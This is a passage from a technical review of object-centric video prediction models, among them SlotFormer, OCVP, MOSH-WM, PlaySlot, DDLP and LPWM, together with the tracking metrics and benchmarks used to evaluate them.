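SCALOR's balls often slowed down and stopped when they met, which is roughly what averaging over different outcomes would produce. But its error was also almost four times G-SWM's in the videos without collisions, so interaction can't be the only reason for G-SWM's lead. STOVE's error hardly differs between the first two rows, so collisions seem to affect it little. Its error is probably higher than G-SWM's more because of difficulty detecting the balls, which it could not do at all in the layered videos.

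A second test used rendered 3D scenes in which a ball rolls into a group of solids and knocks them about. G-SWM was given ten frames, all before the first impact, and predicted the next 90. In its predictions, objects that overlapped in the image collided only if they were also close in depth. SCALOR let objects slide into each other. OP3 failed to keep the ball rolling, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its predicting from the latest state alone. STOVE has the same restriction, but its state includes velocity. G-SWM also made mistakes. In one clip it turned a purple cube into a cylinder, perhaps because the cube in the original video spun when hit. The evidence consists of example clips without scores. Later researchers turned the rendered videos into a standard benchmark called OBJ3D.

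### Attention over slots and time

The models so far carry information about the past in a recurrent state or an explicit velocity. *SlotFormer* (Wu, Dvornik and colleagues, 2022) instead gives a transformer the slots that a trained SAVi extracts from several past frames. With six slots and six frames, the transformer receives 36 vectors, and each can draw on all the others. One layer can compare A's slot with its earlier versions to estimate A's velocity, and with B's slot to estimate the distance between them. The transformer predicts the next slots by adding a learned change to each of the latest ones, and these predictions join the input for the next step.

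Each vector includes a marker for its frame but not for its slot number. If two slots trade places throughout the clip, their predictions trade places too. What the module learns about a collision between one pair of slots therefore applies to any other pair.

*Object-Centric Video Prediction via Decoupling of Object Dynamics and Interactions* (Villar-Corrales, Wahdan and Behnke, 2023) introduces OCVP, a model that splits attention into two kinds. Temporal attention compares a slot with its own past, and relational attention compares the slots within one frame. This reduces the comparisons for the 36 vectors from 1,296 to 432. Plots of the attention look sensible. For example, a moving ball's relational attention falls on the objects it hits.

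Splitting attention, as OCVP does, brought little or no gain in accuracy on MOVi-A, a set of clips with up to ten colliding solids. Villar-Corrales and colleagues scored how well the predicted masks grouped the true pixels after eight predicted frames. An ordinary transformer scored 0.640, the two versions of OCVP 0.632 and 0.636, and a recurrent network 0.619. When scored by the overlap between masks, OCVP led by at most 0.003. Attention seems to help a little, and splitting it seems to matter mainly for reducing computation and making the model easier to interpret.

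Wu and colleagues compared SlotFormer with G-SWM on CLEVRER, a set of videos of small colliding solids. Over 42 predicted frames, SlotFormer's object masks overlapped the true ones by 29.8% on average and G-SWM's by 24.4%. They excluded every clip in which a new object entered during the predicted frames, because the dynamics module can't introduce one.

### State-space models: one memory per slot

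A transformer becomes expensive as the history grows, and a recurrent network has to train one step after another. State-space models avoid both problems by making the recurrence linear:

hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ eₜ, yₜ = Cₜ hₜ

where e is the input, h the memory and y the output. The matrices may depend on the current input but not on h. Two steps in a row give h₂ = A₂A₁h₀ + A₂B₁e₁ + B₂e₂, and a computer can work out such products for different parts of a clip at the same time and join them afterwards.

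An ordinary state-space model would mix all objects in one memory. *Slot State Space Models* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives each slot its own hidden state, with matrices computed from that slot alone. Between these layers, self-attention lets slots exchange information. Separate parts of the network therefore handle free motion and interaction, much like g and h in STOVE. In one test, the SlotSSM received ten frames of bouncing balls and predicted the next 20. The paper reports substantial gains over existing sequence models across its tasks. On finding objects in video, it reports results comparable to or better than those of recurrent methods, with less computation.

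*Learning Local Causal World Models with State Space Models and Attention* (2025) tested whether such a model also recovers which objects influence which. With an added pressure towards few connections, the slot-based state-space model matched or beat a transformer. However, the original transformer's code was not public, so the researchers rebuilt it, and their version gave different results from the published ones. The state-space model averaged very close to the 1.51 wrong connections that the transformer's inventors had reported, so its advantage may come partly from the rebuilt baseline.

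### Borrowing from mechanics

A model can also be designed around energy from the start. Classical mechanics describes a system by its positions Q, its momenta P and an energy function H(Q, P). Positions change at the rate ∂H/∂P and momenta at the rate −∂H/∂Q. A free ball of mass 1 has H = P²/2, so its position changes at rate P and its momentum stays the same. Any motion that follows these rules exactly keeps H constant.

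Slots are an awkward fit, because they mix position with colour and shape. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MOSH-WM*, take Q from the masks instead. Their model assigns each pixel to the slot with the largest share of it and summarises where those pixels lie. P is the change in Q since the last frame. Appearance travels along a separate path and rejoins the prediction just before decoding. The update is a blend:

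Qₜ₊₁ = Qₜ + (1 − α) D^Q + α ∂H/∂P

Pₜ₊₁ = Pₜ + (1 − α) D^P − α ∂H/∂Q

An unrestricted network proposes the changes D^Q and D^P, H is a learned network, and α is 0.5. The model also caps the size of the energy terms.

This kind of update uses H to guide the direction of motion but does not conserve energy, and the MOSH-WM paper does not claim that it does. Even with the correct H and α = 1, these simple steps add energy. For an ideal spring with unit mass and stiffness and a time step of 0.1, energy grows by 1% per step, or about 35% over 30 steps.

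On OBJ3D, with six frames given and 30 predicted, MOSH-WM's error in locating objects was 15% lower than SlotFormer's on average and 9.5% lower in the final frame. The energy function's contribution is less clear. With α reduced to 0.1, the model kept nearly two thirds of its advantage over SlotFormer in image error. Wang and colleagues don't report results for a version with mask-based positions and α = 0, which would isolate its effect. MOSH-WM's training also included rollouts of up to 30 frames and a loss on object paths, either of which could help by itself. All results come from single runs.

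### Left or right

A scene can have several possible futures even when its physics is simple. Suppose a ball is about to turn left or right with equal probability, ending near −0.5 or +0.5 with a spread of 0.05. The Gaussian that best fits these outcomes has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.50. It assigns the point straight ahead 1.6 times the probability density of either real destination, although the ball never goes there. STOVE and SCALOR predict positions with a single Gaussian. Their samples can vary in how sharply an object turns in one direction, but the distribution for a single step cannot have separate peaks for two directions.

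G-SWM first samples a state variable from a Gaussian, and a network then turns that sample into the distribution for position, appearance and other attributes. The network could, for example, map positive values to "right" and negative values to "left". Each sample would then give a narrow prediction, and the predictions from many samples would form two peaks.

During training, however, the encoder could infer the new position directly from the frame, bypassing the state variable. Lin and colleagues prevented this by having the encoder infer only the state variable, from which the generative network computes everything else, including the position.

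One test of G-SWM used a ball that moves down the middle and then heads for the bottom left or bottom right corner. SCALOR, STOVE and G-SWM without the state variable all failed to reproduce the two paths, while the full G-SWM came close. In a harder test, several agents moved through random mazes, going straight along corridors and choosing a direction at random at each junction. After five real frames, G-SWM's agents stayed in the corridors and took different valid routes in different samples. Without the state variable, or without information about the background, noticeably more of them left the corridors. Encoding the full background instead of the crop near each agent eventually worked about as well, but took much longer to learn.

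### Latent actions

SlotFormer and OCVP predict a single future from a given sequence of past frames. This works for videos of balls, but a robot arm can move in many different ways after the same sequence. *PlaySlot* (Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2025) represents the missing information as a latent action, which an inverse dynamics module infers from the slots of two consecutive frames. The predictor then uses the earlier slots and this action to predict the later slots.

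An unrestricted latent action could simply contain the next frame, so PlaySlot restricts it in two ways. First, for robot videos, the latent action has only 16 numbers, compared with 128 for each slot. Second, it is a sum, z = p + v, where p is the nearest of eight learned prototypes and v is the remainder. If an arm moves right and slightly up, p might represent "right" and v the small upward part. The prototypes have no labels, but in simulated videos of a robot pushing blocks, repeating one of them moved the arm steadily right, and repeating others moved it left or up.

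On these videos, PlaySlot's image error was about half that of SlotFormer and OCVP, whose predictions blurred the possible futures together. Much of that gap was inevitable, because PlaySlot's actions came from the real future frames, while the other two models had no information from those frames. Denton and Fergus's scene-centric model also received latents from future frames. PlaySlot did better than that model on block pushing, where objects collide, but clearly worse on videos of an arm pressing a button.

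One action for the whole scene is not enough when several objects move independently. In tests with up to five shapes that changed direction at random, the single-action version got much worse with more than two shapes, while a version with one action per slot kept working. Daniel and colleagues infer one action for each particle.

For a real forecast, the action has to come from a user or from a policy that PlaySlot has learned from demonstrations. *TextOCVP* (2025) uses a written description instead. G-SWM needs no such input because it can sample a turn from the prior over its state variable.

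### Training together or in two stages

R-NEM, OP3, STOVE and G-SWM train the dynamics module and the object encoder together. SlotFormer, OCVP, PlaySlot and MOSH-WM first train the encoder and decoder, then freeze them and train only the dynamics. Their loss compares the predicted slots with those the frozen encoder extracts from the real future frame, usually with an added image term. Wu and colleagues found that the image term in SlotFormer helped preserve colour and shape but had little effect on motion.

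Freezing the encoder prevents it from making all slots nearly constant, which would make them trivial to predict. Models trained jointly on the ELBO avoid this problem because their latents must also reconstruct the frame. Training in two stages also makes it easy to use the same dynamics module with a different encoder. Wu and colleagues used SAVi for simple scenes and a stronger slot model, STEVE, for more realistic ones.

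A dynamics module trained after the encoder can use only the information already in the slots. SAVi learns to reconstruct the current frame, which does not require encoding velocity, so SlotFormer has to infer motion from differences between frames. Its image error on OBJ3D was 16% higher with three input frames than with six. Training the dynamics module also does not correct mistakes in the slots. SAVi could not handle some CLEVRER videos, so Wu and colleagues had to build a modified version before they could train any dynamics on them. In joint training, prediction errors also update the encoder and can change how it describes objects.

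STOVE's results suggest that joint training is better for simple physics, while two-stage models have made more progress on complicated scenes. But these models also differ in their encoders, predictors and data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the training method.

### How errors compound

If a dynamics module gets velocity slightly wrong, its position error grows with every frame. Collisions make the error grow much faster. Suppose one of the balls from the first example is off by 0.005 to the side when it hits another nearly head-on. The line between their centres then tilts by about 0.005/0.10 = 0.05 radians, and the struck ball's direction is wrong by the same angle. After it has travelled 0.5, it is off by 0.025, five times the original error. If it then hits a third ball, that ball will be off by about 0.125 after travelling the same distance, which is more than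 a ball's diameter. From then on, the model may predict collisions that never happen and miss ones that do.

The way a model is trained can add to this. Under teacher forcing, the dynamics module always receives correct slots and predicts one step. In a rollout it receives its own slightly wrong slots, which were absent from its training. SlotFormer and OCVP are instead trained on their own predictions. When Villar-Corrales and colleagues switched OCVP to teacher forcing, image quality on Obj3D fell by 0.5 decibels over 15 predicted frames and by 3.3 over 25. The same change raised SlotFormer's image error by about a third.

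STOVE stayed stable for 100,000 steps after training on eight frames at a time, so long training rollouts aren't the only way to keep predictions stable. Its state doesn't describe what a ball looks like, so a ball's appearance cannot degrade during a rollout. Slots contain everything about an object, and in SlotFormer's and MOSH-WM's rollouts, errors in colour and shape build up along with errors in position.

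### Physics or extrapolation?

A model can have a low prediction error without learning much physics. Most objects in OBJ3D stand still until something hits them. Over 15 frames, repeating the last observed frame scored 0.911 for structural similarity, and OCVP scored 0.932. STOVE's large lead over a straight-line motion baseline is also ambiguous. The baseline's balls stick to the walls, so some of the lead comes from learning to bounce off a wall, which a model that predicts each ball independently could also do.

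Scores restricted to colliding objects are more informative, and so are tests with more balls than in training. R-NEM and R-SQAIR improved on both, which is good evidence that they learned something about collisions that applies to any pair of objects. STOVE's energy test is stricter because energy should stay constant whatever its value, and the learned physics passed only near the training data.

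Predicted slots can also be tested by using them to answer questions about the future. For CLEVRER, Wu and colleagues gave SlotFormer's predicted slots to a model that answers questions such as whether two objects will collide, and its accuracy on these questions rose from 87.3% to 93.3%. Physion contains realistic simulations of objects that fall, roll, drape and topple, and the task is to predict whether two objects will touch. A simple classifier reached 65.2% from the observed frames alone and 67.1% with SlotFormer's rollout, compared with 74.7% for people. With teacher forcing, the rollout added only 0.2 points. On both tests, most of the accuracy was possible without simulation, and SlotFormer's dynamics added much less on Physion, where the scenes are more varied.

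## Particles: explicit positions at larger scale

Slots have no position variable, and AIR, which has one, finds objects one at a time. Deep latent particles have explicit positions, and the model computes all of them at once. *Unsupervised Image Representation Learning with Deep Latent Particles* (Daniel and Tamar, 2022) introduced them with DLP, a model of still images that can work with more than 30 objects. SCALOR also processes objects in parallel, but it ties each one to a grid cell. DLP's particles can lie anywhere in the image, and several can describe one large object.

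### From patches to points

DLP first cuts the image into patches 8 or 16 pixels wide. A small convolutional network turns each patch into a heatmap, and an operation called spatial softmax reduces the heatmap to one point. It rescales the heatmap into probabilities that add up to 1 and takes the average coordinate. In the horizontal direction,

μ = Σᵢ xᵢ Pᵢ, σ² = Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)² Pᵢ

where Pᵢ is the total probability in column i. Suppose a patch has columns 0 to 15 and contains the edge of a ball. If the heatmap puts 0.8 of the probability in column 12 and 0.1 in each neighbouring column, the point lands at 12 with a variance of 0.2. In a blank patch, the probability may be spread evenly. The point then lands in the middle, at 7.5, with a variance of about 21. A low variance therefore suggests that the patch contains something worth describing. Because the point moves smoothly as the heatmap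 changes, training can adjust it by ordinary gradients.

These points, called keypoints, are the centres of DLP's prior over positions. A separate encoder takes in the whole image and places the particles, and the KL penalty pulls them towards the keypoints. The two sets have no common order and may differ in size, so an ordinary KL divergence doesn't apply. Daniel and Tamar use this penalty instead:

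Σ_particles min_keypoints KL(particle ‖ keypoint) + Σ_keypoints min_particles KL(particle ‖ keypoint)

The first sum keeps every particle near some keypoint, and the second discourages the encoder from leaving a keypoint with no particle nearby.

A prior that depends on the image cannot generate a first frame from nothing. *DDLP* (Daniel and Tamar, 2023) therefore uses a separately trained diffusion model to generate the particles for the first four frames when sampling whole videos.

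### What a particle contains

In DLP, a particle has only a position and an appearance code. The DDLP paper adds the other variables that SCALOR and G-SWM had shown to be useful:

| Variable | Numbers | Role in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 2 | Where the particle's patch goes |
| Size | 2 | The patch's height and width |
| Depth | 1 | Which of two overlapping particles is in front |
| Transparency | 1 | 0 if the particle is invisible, 1 if it is fully visible |
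| Appearance | usually 3 to 12 | The patch's colours and mask |

One more particle represents the background. It has only an appearance code, which the encoder computes from a copy of the image with the areas around the other particles blanked out.

Transparency replaces AIR's presence variable. It follows a Beta distribution, which is continuous between 0 and 1, so training can use the reparameterisation trick. The prior still favours particles that are almost invisible or almost opaque. In Daniel and colleagues' Latent Particle World Model (LPWM), about 95% of the prior's probability lies within 0.01 of 0 or 1.

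The decoder draws a small patch and a mask for each particle, then blends the patches. Where patches overlap, each one's weight is its mask value times 1 / (1 + e^depth), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. This keeps overlapping objects from adding up to an impossible brightness, as they do in AIR. If two opaque particles with depths of −2 and 2 cover the same pixel, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the nearer object dominates but the farther one shows through faintly. With depths of −5 and 5, less than 1% shows through. Depth is only an order for drawing and needn't match the real distance from the camera.

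DDLP describes a scene compactly. In one test, on traffic camera footage with up to 20 cars in view, it used 25 particles and a background, which total 358 numbers per frame. Daniel and Tamar also trained SlotFormer on this footage, using ten slots of 128 numbers each, the most their hardware allowed. Some slots covered more than one car.

### DDLP: tracking each particle

DLP extracts particles from every frame independently, so, as with AIR, their order can change between frames. DDLP keeps them aligned by searching for each particle near its last position:

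1. It crops a window around the particle's previous position from both the previous frame and the current one.
2. It slides one crop over the other and records how well they match at each shift, which gives a map of where the object has probably moved.
3. The encoder takes in the current crop and this map, and outputs the particle's new position as an offset from the old one, along with its other variables.

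Every step is differentiable, so the tracker trains together with the rest of the model. The dynamics module is a transformer in which each particle can attend to all particles in the current and earlier frames. Its predictions serve as the prior in the ELBO. The first four frames use a fixed prior, because a single frame contains no information about velocity.

Daniel and Tamar tested DDLP's tracker on clips of three colliding balls. Over the first ten predicted frames, the full model's summed position error was 0.149, compared with 0.256 for G-SWM. Tracking was essential to this design, since encoding each frame independently raised the error to 2.736, about 18 times as much. Replacing DDLP's scheme for marking time and particle number with a standard one raised the error only to 0.157.

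DDLP also had to encode the frames one after another, since its search in each frame starts from the positions found in the previous one. The search fails if an object moves too far between frames. With a window of 32 pixels, for example, a car that moves 4 pixels per frame is easy to follow. If the video is cut to every fifth frame, the car moves 20 pixels at a time and its centre leaves the window.

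DDLP also follows a fixed set of particles and has no discovery step, so it often misses objects that enter after the first frame. Daniel and Tamar suggest adding a mechanism like G-SWM's for creating and removing particles. They note that DDLP does not account for camera movement and would need patches of several sizes to handle objects of very different sizes.

Explicit positions make it easy to change a scene. Daniel and Tamar could move a ball to the right by adding 0.2, a tenth of the frame's width, to its horizontal position in each of the first four frames. The transformer then predicted a new sequence with different collisions. The example clips look plausible, but there is no true outcome to compare them with.

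### LPWM's encoder and decoder

LPWM drops the tracker. Its encoder computes one keypoint per patch and turns each into a particle, so a 128-by-128-pixel frame with 16-pixel patches always has 64 particles, in the same order. For example, the particle from the third patch in the top row is particle 3 in every frame. LPWM therefore doesn't need to match particles between frames and can encode all frames in parallel.

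LPWM's encoder shifts each particle from its keypoint towards the centre of the object, then infers its size and transparency from a crop. An attention layer infers depth by comparing all the particles, because whether an object is in front depends on the others. The decoder is similar to DDLP's but draws only some of the particles. For the solids in OBJ3D, it draws at most 12 of 64 during training, choosing those with the most certain positions. For BAIR, which contains videos of a real robot arm among household objects, it draws up to 90 of 256. When generating a video, LPWM skips particles whose transparency value is zero.

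With a particle for every patch, the model could leave them all visible at the patch centres, which would reduce LPWM to an ordinary patch-based model. To prevent this, Daniel and colleagues add the sum of the squared transparencies to the loss. If four fixed particles each draw a quarter of a ball, they add 4 to this sum, while a single particle centred on the ball adds 1. The KL penalty for position, size, depth and appearance is also multiplied by transparency, so invisible particles add almost nothing to it. Together these terms serve a similar purpose to AIR's presence penalty. As in AIR, the researchers set the weights. For each dataset they also choose the patch size and the number of particles to draw, and these choices influence how finely the model divides a scene.

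On real footage, LPWM's reconstruction error also compares features from VGG, a network trained to classify labelled photographs. LPWM's training therefore depends indirectly on image labels, although the videos need none.

### The context module: two ways to choose an action

The context module supplies LPWM's latent actions. It is a transformer that outputs a seven-number action for every particle, with a mean and a spread for each number. It has two output heads:

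- The inverse dynamics head takes in the particles up to and including the next frame, and infers the action that led to that frame.
- The latent policy head takes in only the particles up to the current frame, and predicts which actions are likely.

LPWM uses the inverse dynamics head during training, when the next frame is available. To generate a video, it samples actions from the latent policy. For each frame after the first, with c for the latent actions, the loss is

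reconstruction error + β KL( q(zₜ|xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ|z₁ … zₜ₋₁, c₁ … cₜ₋₁) ) + β KL( inverse(cₜ₋₁|z₁ … zₜ) ‖ policy(cₜ₋₁|z₁ … zₜ₋₁) )

The first KL term compares the particles that the encoder finds in the new frame with those that the dynamics module predicted. The second compares the outputs of the policy head and the inverse dynamics head. It trains the policy to predict the kinds of action that occur in real videos, and it discourages the inverse dynamics head from copying the whole next frame into the latent action, because the policy could not have predicted all that detail.

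Suppose a gripper turns left or right with equal probability, and one of the seven numbers encodes the direction. The inverse dynamics head returns a Gaussian with a mean of −1 for left or +1 for right, and a standard deviation of 0.1. The policy can't predict the direction, so its best Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. The penalty is about 2.3 nats for either turn. For a cup that stands still, both heads can return the same distribution, so the penalty can be zero. Denton and Fergus used the same kind of learned prior for whole frames.

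The policy's Gaussian has only one peak, but the dynamics module can map samples from it to separate left and right turns, as G-SWM does with its state variable. Daniel and colleagues show different plausible continuations of the same opening frame in robot and *Super Mario Bros.* videos.

Giving each particle its own action is useful when several things move independently. In *Super Mario Bros*, for example, the player's button presses don't control the enemies. If three characters can each go left or right, a single action for the whole scene must distinguish eight combinations. With separate actions, each particle's action only needs to encode left or right.

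The context module also accepts outside instructions. LPWM sends a known robot command to every particle, and the module computes its effect on each one. For a written instruction, a pretrained language model converts the words into vectors, which join the particles in the transformer. For a goal image, LPWM encodes the image into particles and pairs each current particle with the goal particle from the same patch. Later work on planning builds on the use of goal images.

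### The dynamics module

The dynamics module takes the particles and their latent actions and outputs a distribution over the next particles. Like OCVP, it splits attention into a spatial step, within each frame, and a temporal step, over each particle's own past. For 64 particles and 20 frames, this split reduces the number of comparisons per layer from 1.6 million to about 108,000. The latent actions rescale and shift the values inside each layer.

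LPWM trains with teacher forcing, which reduced accuracy in SlotFormer and OCVP. The LPWM paper doesn't report a comparison with training on the model's own predictions.

LPWM can also introduce new objects during a rollout, which DDLP could not do. If an enemy enters from the right, an invisible particle at that edge becomes visible. The penalty on latent actions applies to invisible particles too, so that the actions can also explain such changes. This gives LPWM a form of object discovery without a separate step, and the number of visible particles can rise and fall.

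### One action for the scene or one for each particle?

Daniel and colleagues compared several kinds of latent action on the Sketchy robot videos, after ten passes through the training data. They averaged the particles' actions to get a single action for the scene. In the table, PSNR measures pixel accuracy in decibels, and LPIPS measures differences in the features of a pretrained network.

| Latent actions | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | FVD (lower is better) |
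|---|---|---|---|
| Per particle, 1 number | 27.71 | 0.081 | 177.64 |
| Per particle, 3 numbers | 29.08 | 0.070 | 117.46 |
| Per particle, 7 numbers | 28.55 | 0.072 | 120.32 |
| Per particle, 14 numbers | 28.81 | 0.069 | 121.02 |
| One for the scene, 7 numbers | 27.24 | 0.087 | 100.75 |

Daniel and colleagues conclude that separate actions are essential for strong performance, but their results support this only for PSNR and LPIPS, which they measured using latent actions inferred from the real future. A single action lets the inverse dynamics head pass seven numbers about each real next frame to the dynamics module. Separate actions let it pass 455, seven for each of the 64 particles and seven for the background. The predictions with separate actions therefore match the real video better partly because the model has more information about it.

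FVD is the fairer test of forecasting because the model has to sample its own actions, and the single action scored clearly better on it. Daniel and colleagues suggest that a variable for the whole scene may help generation. One possible reason is that if several particles describe one gripper and LPWM samples a separate action for each, the parts may not move together, whereas a shared action moves them consistently. A model with both kinds of action might do better, but the paper doesn't test one.

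The experiment gives little reason to prefer seven numbers over three, although Daniel and colleagues report that seven worked best across their datasets in full training. They also tested averaging by attention and a simpler way of marking each particle's position. These two variants have identical scores in the paper on all four measures, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

### Is a particle an object?

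LPWM does not need tracking because each particle stays near the patch it came from. Daniel and colleagues describe this as a compromise between fixed patches and DDLP's particles, which can cross the whole frame. When an object reaches the edge of a particle's region, the particle's features pass to a neighbouring particle, so a ball that rolls across a frame eight patches wide is described by several particles in turn.

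Each LPWM particle is thus tied to a place rather than an object. A single SCALOR latent can follow a pedestrian's whole path, but an LPWM particle would follow only a short stretch of it before becoming invisible or starting to describe something else. Recovering the full path would require an extra step to link particles by position and appearance, which is the matching problem that DDLP's tracker was designed to avoid.

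The hand-over also makes prediction harder. In the temporal step, a particle draws only on its own past, but the ball's recent motion is in the history of the particle that had it before, so the new particle has to get the ball's speed through the spatial step. The transformer can learn to do this, but a model with persistent object latents doesn't have to. Editing becomes harder too, because moving a ball across the table means switching off one particle and copying its contents into another, whereas a short move only requires changing one position variable.

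Daniel and colleagues report that LPWM preserves object permanence, meaning that objects stay intact and don't vanish during a rollout. This claim is about the generated images, in which a red cube can stay red and solid for 44 frames even if three different particles represent it over that time. Neither the image scores nor FVD would reflect the change in particles.

A particle can also cover less than an object. When Daniel and Tamar trained DLP on photographs of faces, moving the particle on the nose moved only the nose. A robot arm is too large and oddly shaped to fit in one small patch, so it probably needs several particles, and LPWM does not record that they belong together. It is reasonable to call a particle an object when it represents a small cube that stays near one patch, but a particle on an arm that sweeps across the frame is closer to a movable piece of the picture.

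### The range of scenes

LPWM has 103 to 147 million parameters, compared with 10 million for its predecessor, DDLP. Training takes a few days on one graphics processor for smaller datasets and up to two weeks on eight for the largest, which include a collection of about 180,000 real robot episodes. These scenes are considerably more complex than videos of coloured balls. Daniel and colleagues report that LPWM achieves better image scores than earlier object-centric models on most of their tests.

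According to the LPWM paper, the model depends on videos with little camera motion and recurring kinds of scene, such as robot workspaces and video games, and is not yet suitable for general video. The camera need not be completely still, since the *Super Mario Bros* clips scroll, but the same few types of object keep appearing in those clips. When a camera pans, everything in view moves across the grid at once, and many particles have to pass their contents to other particles in the same frame. In a video of a walk through a city, this would happen while unfamiliar objects kept entering the view.

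## How well object identity survives occlusion and time

Image quality is a poor guide to whether a model keeps track of objects, as LPWM's hand-overs between particles show. Researchers measure identity separately by comparing a model's masks with labelled ones over a whole clip, using the labels only for scoring.

### Scoring a clip

Jiang and colleagues measured SCALOR's tracking with MOTA, which is 100% minus the total number of misses, false positives and identity switches as a percentage of the true objects counted in every frame. A miss is a true object without a matching predicted mask, and a false positive is a predicted mask without a matching object. An identity switch occurs when an object's match changes from one latent to another. A predicted mask usually matches an object if its intersection over union (IoU) with the object's true mask exceeds 0.5. IoU is the number of pixels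 the two masks share, divided by the number in at least one of them. MOTA can fall below zero because there is no upper limit on the number of false positives.

FG-ARI measures only segmentation when computed frame by frame, but over a whole clip it also drops when objects switch slots. It excludes background pixels, so it doesn't penalise masks that extend into the background. Mean best overlap (mBO) does, because it takes each true object's highest IoU with any single slot's mask, then averages over objects.

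IDF1 and HOTA are scores from the tracking literature. IDF1 pairs each object with one slot for the whole clip and measures how many detections fit that pairing. HOTA combines detection accuracy with the consistency of the pairing over time.

Suppose a ten-frame clip shows the digits 3 and 7, each covering 80 pixels, and a model with two slots produces perfect masks in every frame.

| What the slots do | FG-ARI, per frame | FG-ARI, whole clip | mBO, whole clip | IDF1 | MOTA |
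|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never swap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Swap once, after frame 9 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 90% |
| Swap once, after frame 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 90% |
| Swap after every frame | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 10% |

MOTA counts each switch once, however long the mix-up lasts, so a model can score 90% even if it mixes up the two digits for half the clip. The other whole-clip scores depend on the total time each slot spends on each digit, so they can't distinguish one lasting swap from constant flickering.

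Results on real video are similar. *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares a slot model run separately on each frame of YouTube-VIS with SlotContrast, which carries slots forward between frames. The two models had nearly the same adjusted Rand index (ARI, with the background included) when each image was scored separately, at 0.417 and 0.419, but over whole videos the frame-by-frame model fell to 0.121 and SlotContrast to 0.321.

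### A benchmark from 2020

In 2020 most research groups were still testing their models on their own choice of data and tasks. For *Benchmarking Unsupervised Object Representations for Video Sequences*, Weis, Chitta and colleagues ran several models on the same four synthetic datasets:

- SpMOT has simple sprites that move in straight lines on black.
- VOR has a camera moving through a 3D room of stationary objects.
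- VMDS has one to four coloured sprites that wander and cross.
- texVMDS is like VMDS, but with sprites and a moving background cut from photographs.

SCALOR, OP3 and TBA (Tracking by Animation) were existing models. TBA draws objects from templates, much as AIR pastes patches, and needs the background removed first. The researchers built ViMON as a video version of MONet. It passes each slot's previous mask to the network that proposes the new one, and a recurrent network carries each slot's history. The table gives MOTA in per cent. The last two columns show results on special versions of VMDS, one with heavy occlusion and one in which all sprites in a clip share a colour.

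| Model | SpMOT | VOR | VMDS | texVMDS | Heavy occlusion | Same colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONet, frame by frame | 70.2 | 37.0 | 49.4 | −73.3 | n/a | n/a |
| ViMON | 92.9 | 89.0 | 86.8 | −85.5 | 67.1 | 72.2 |
| OP3 | 89.1 | 65.4 | 91.7 | −110.4 | 85.3 | 51.5 |
| TBA | 79.7 | n/a | 54.5 | n/a | 37.5 | 47.2 |
| SCALOR | 94.9 | 74.6 | 74.1 | −99.2 | 58.8 | 53.7 |

SCALOR led on the simplest sprites but came third on VMDS. Identity switches contributed little to the drop, since on VMDS it missed 20.7% of objects and switched identities for only 0.8%. It often treated two sprites as one when they overlapped as they entered the frame, because each cell of its grid can propose only one object. MONet, by contrast, detected 92.4% of objects on SpMOT for most of their time in view but kept only 50.4% of them in the same slot.

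In the occlusion set, at least two sprites cross at the same point, and one is often out of sight for a few frames. OP3 lost about 6 points there, while the other three lost 15 to 20. SCALOR and TBA have explicit depth variables, which should help when one object covers another, yet they did worse than ViMON, which has none.

OP3 performed strongly but depended heavily on colour, losing 40 points when all the sprites were the same colour. Weis and colleagues explain that the models tend to merge such sprites into one slot, and that missing an object that matches its background adds little to the pixel error used in training. But no model did much worse when sprites gradually changed colour during a clip. Colour seems to help these models separate objects within a frame more than it helps them recognise an object from one frame to the next.

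Every model failed on texVMDS, although people can easily pick out the moving shapes. ViMON's identity-switch rate was just 0.3%, but this is weak evidence that it preserves identity, because it matched only 35% of the objects and so had few chances to switch them.

### Scores on harder videos

The MOVi datasets have since replaced sprites as the usual synthetic test. *VONet* (Yu and Xu, 2024) describes MOVi-A and MOVi-B as showing plain objects, and C, D and E as showing textured everyday objects on realistic backgrounds. Clips in D and E contain up to 23 objects, compared with up to 10 in the others, and in E the camera also moves. For real footage, researchers mostly use YouTube-VIS. OVIS is harder, with crowded scenes, heavy occlusion and videos of up to 500 frames.

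*TSA* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) compares recent slot models on both kinds of video. The models all reconstruct features from a pretrained network instead of generating frames. RandSF.Q changes how a model predicts its next slots, and SmoothSA improves slot initialization in the first frame. TSA lets a slot become inactive when its object is out of sight.

| Model | MOVi-C: FG-ARI | IDF1 | MOVi-E: FG-ARI | IDF1 | YouTube-VIS: FG-ARI | IDF1 | OVIS: FG-ARI | IDF1 |
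|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| RandSF.Q | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| SmoothSA | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| TSA | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The same models score very differently on FG-ARI and IDF1. On MOVi-E, SlotContrast scores well on FG-ARI but very poorly on IDF1. Loose masks explain part of the gap. SlotContrast's mBO on MOVi-E is only 0.21, so many of its masks overlap their objects too little to count as detections, even if each slot stays on the same object. IDF1 also falls when several slots split one object, even if no slots swap objects. *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* (2026) treats this splitting as a separate problem. A low IDF1 therefore doesn't prove that a model lost track of an object's identity.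 However, a high FG-ARI is weak evidence that a program could follow one particular object.

SemanticSlots, which searches each frame for the objects its slots represent, scored slightly higher than TSA on YouTube-VIS in FG-ARI (0.78) and clearly higher in mBO (0.63 versus 0.54). However, Sabri and colleagues used a larger feature network and did not report IDF1 or HOTA.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Internalizing Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning without Explicit Regularization* (2026) notes that researchers often use different code, image resolutions and feature networks. SlotContrast's FG-ARI on YouTube-VIS is 0.49 in Nguyen and colleagues' tests and 0.36 in Li and colleagues' tests, which used a different version of the dataset. This difference of 0.13 is as large as many claimed improvements.

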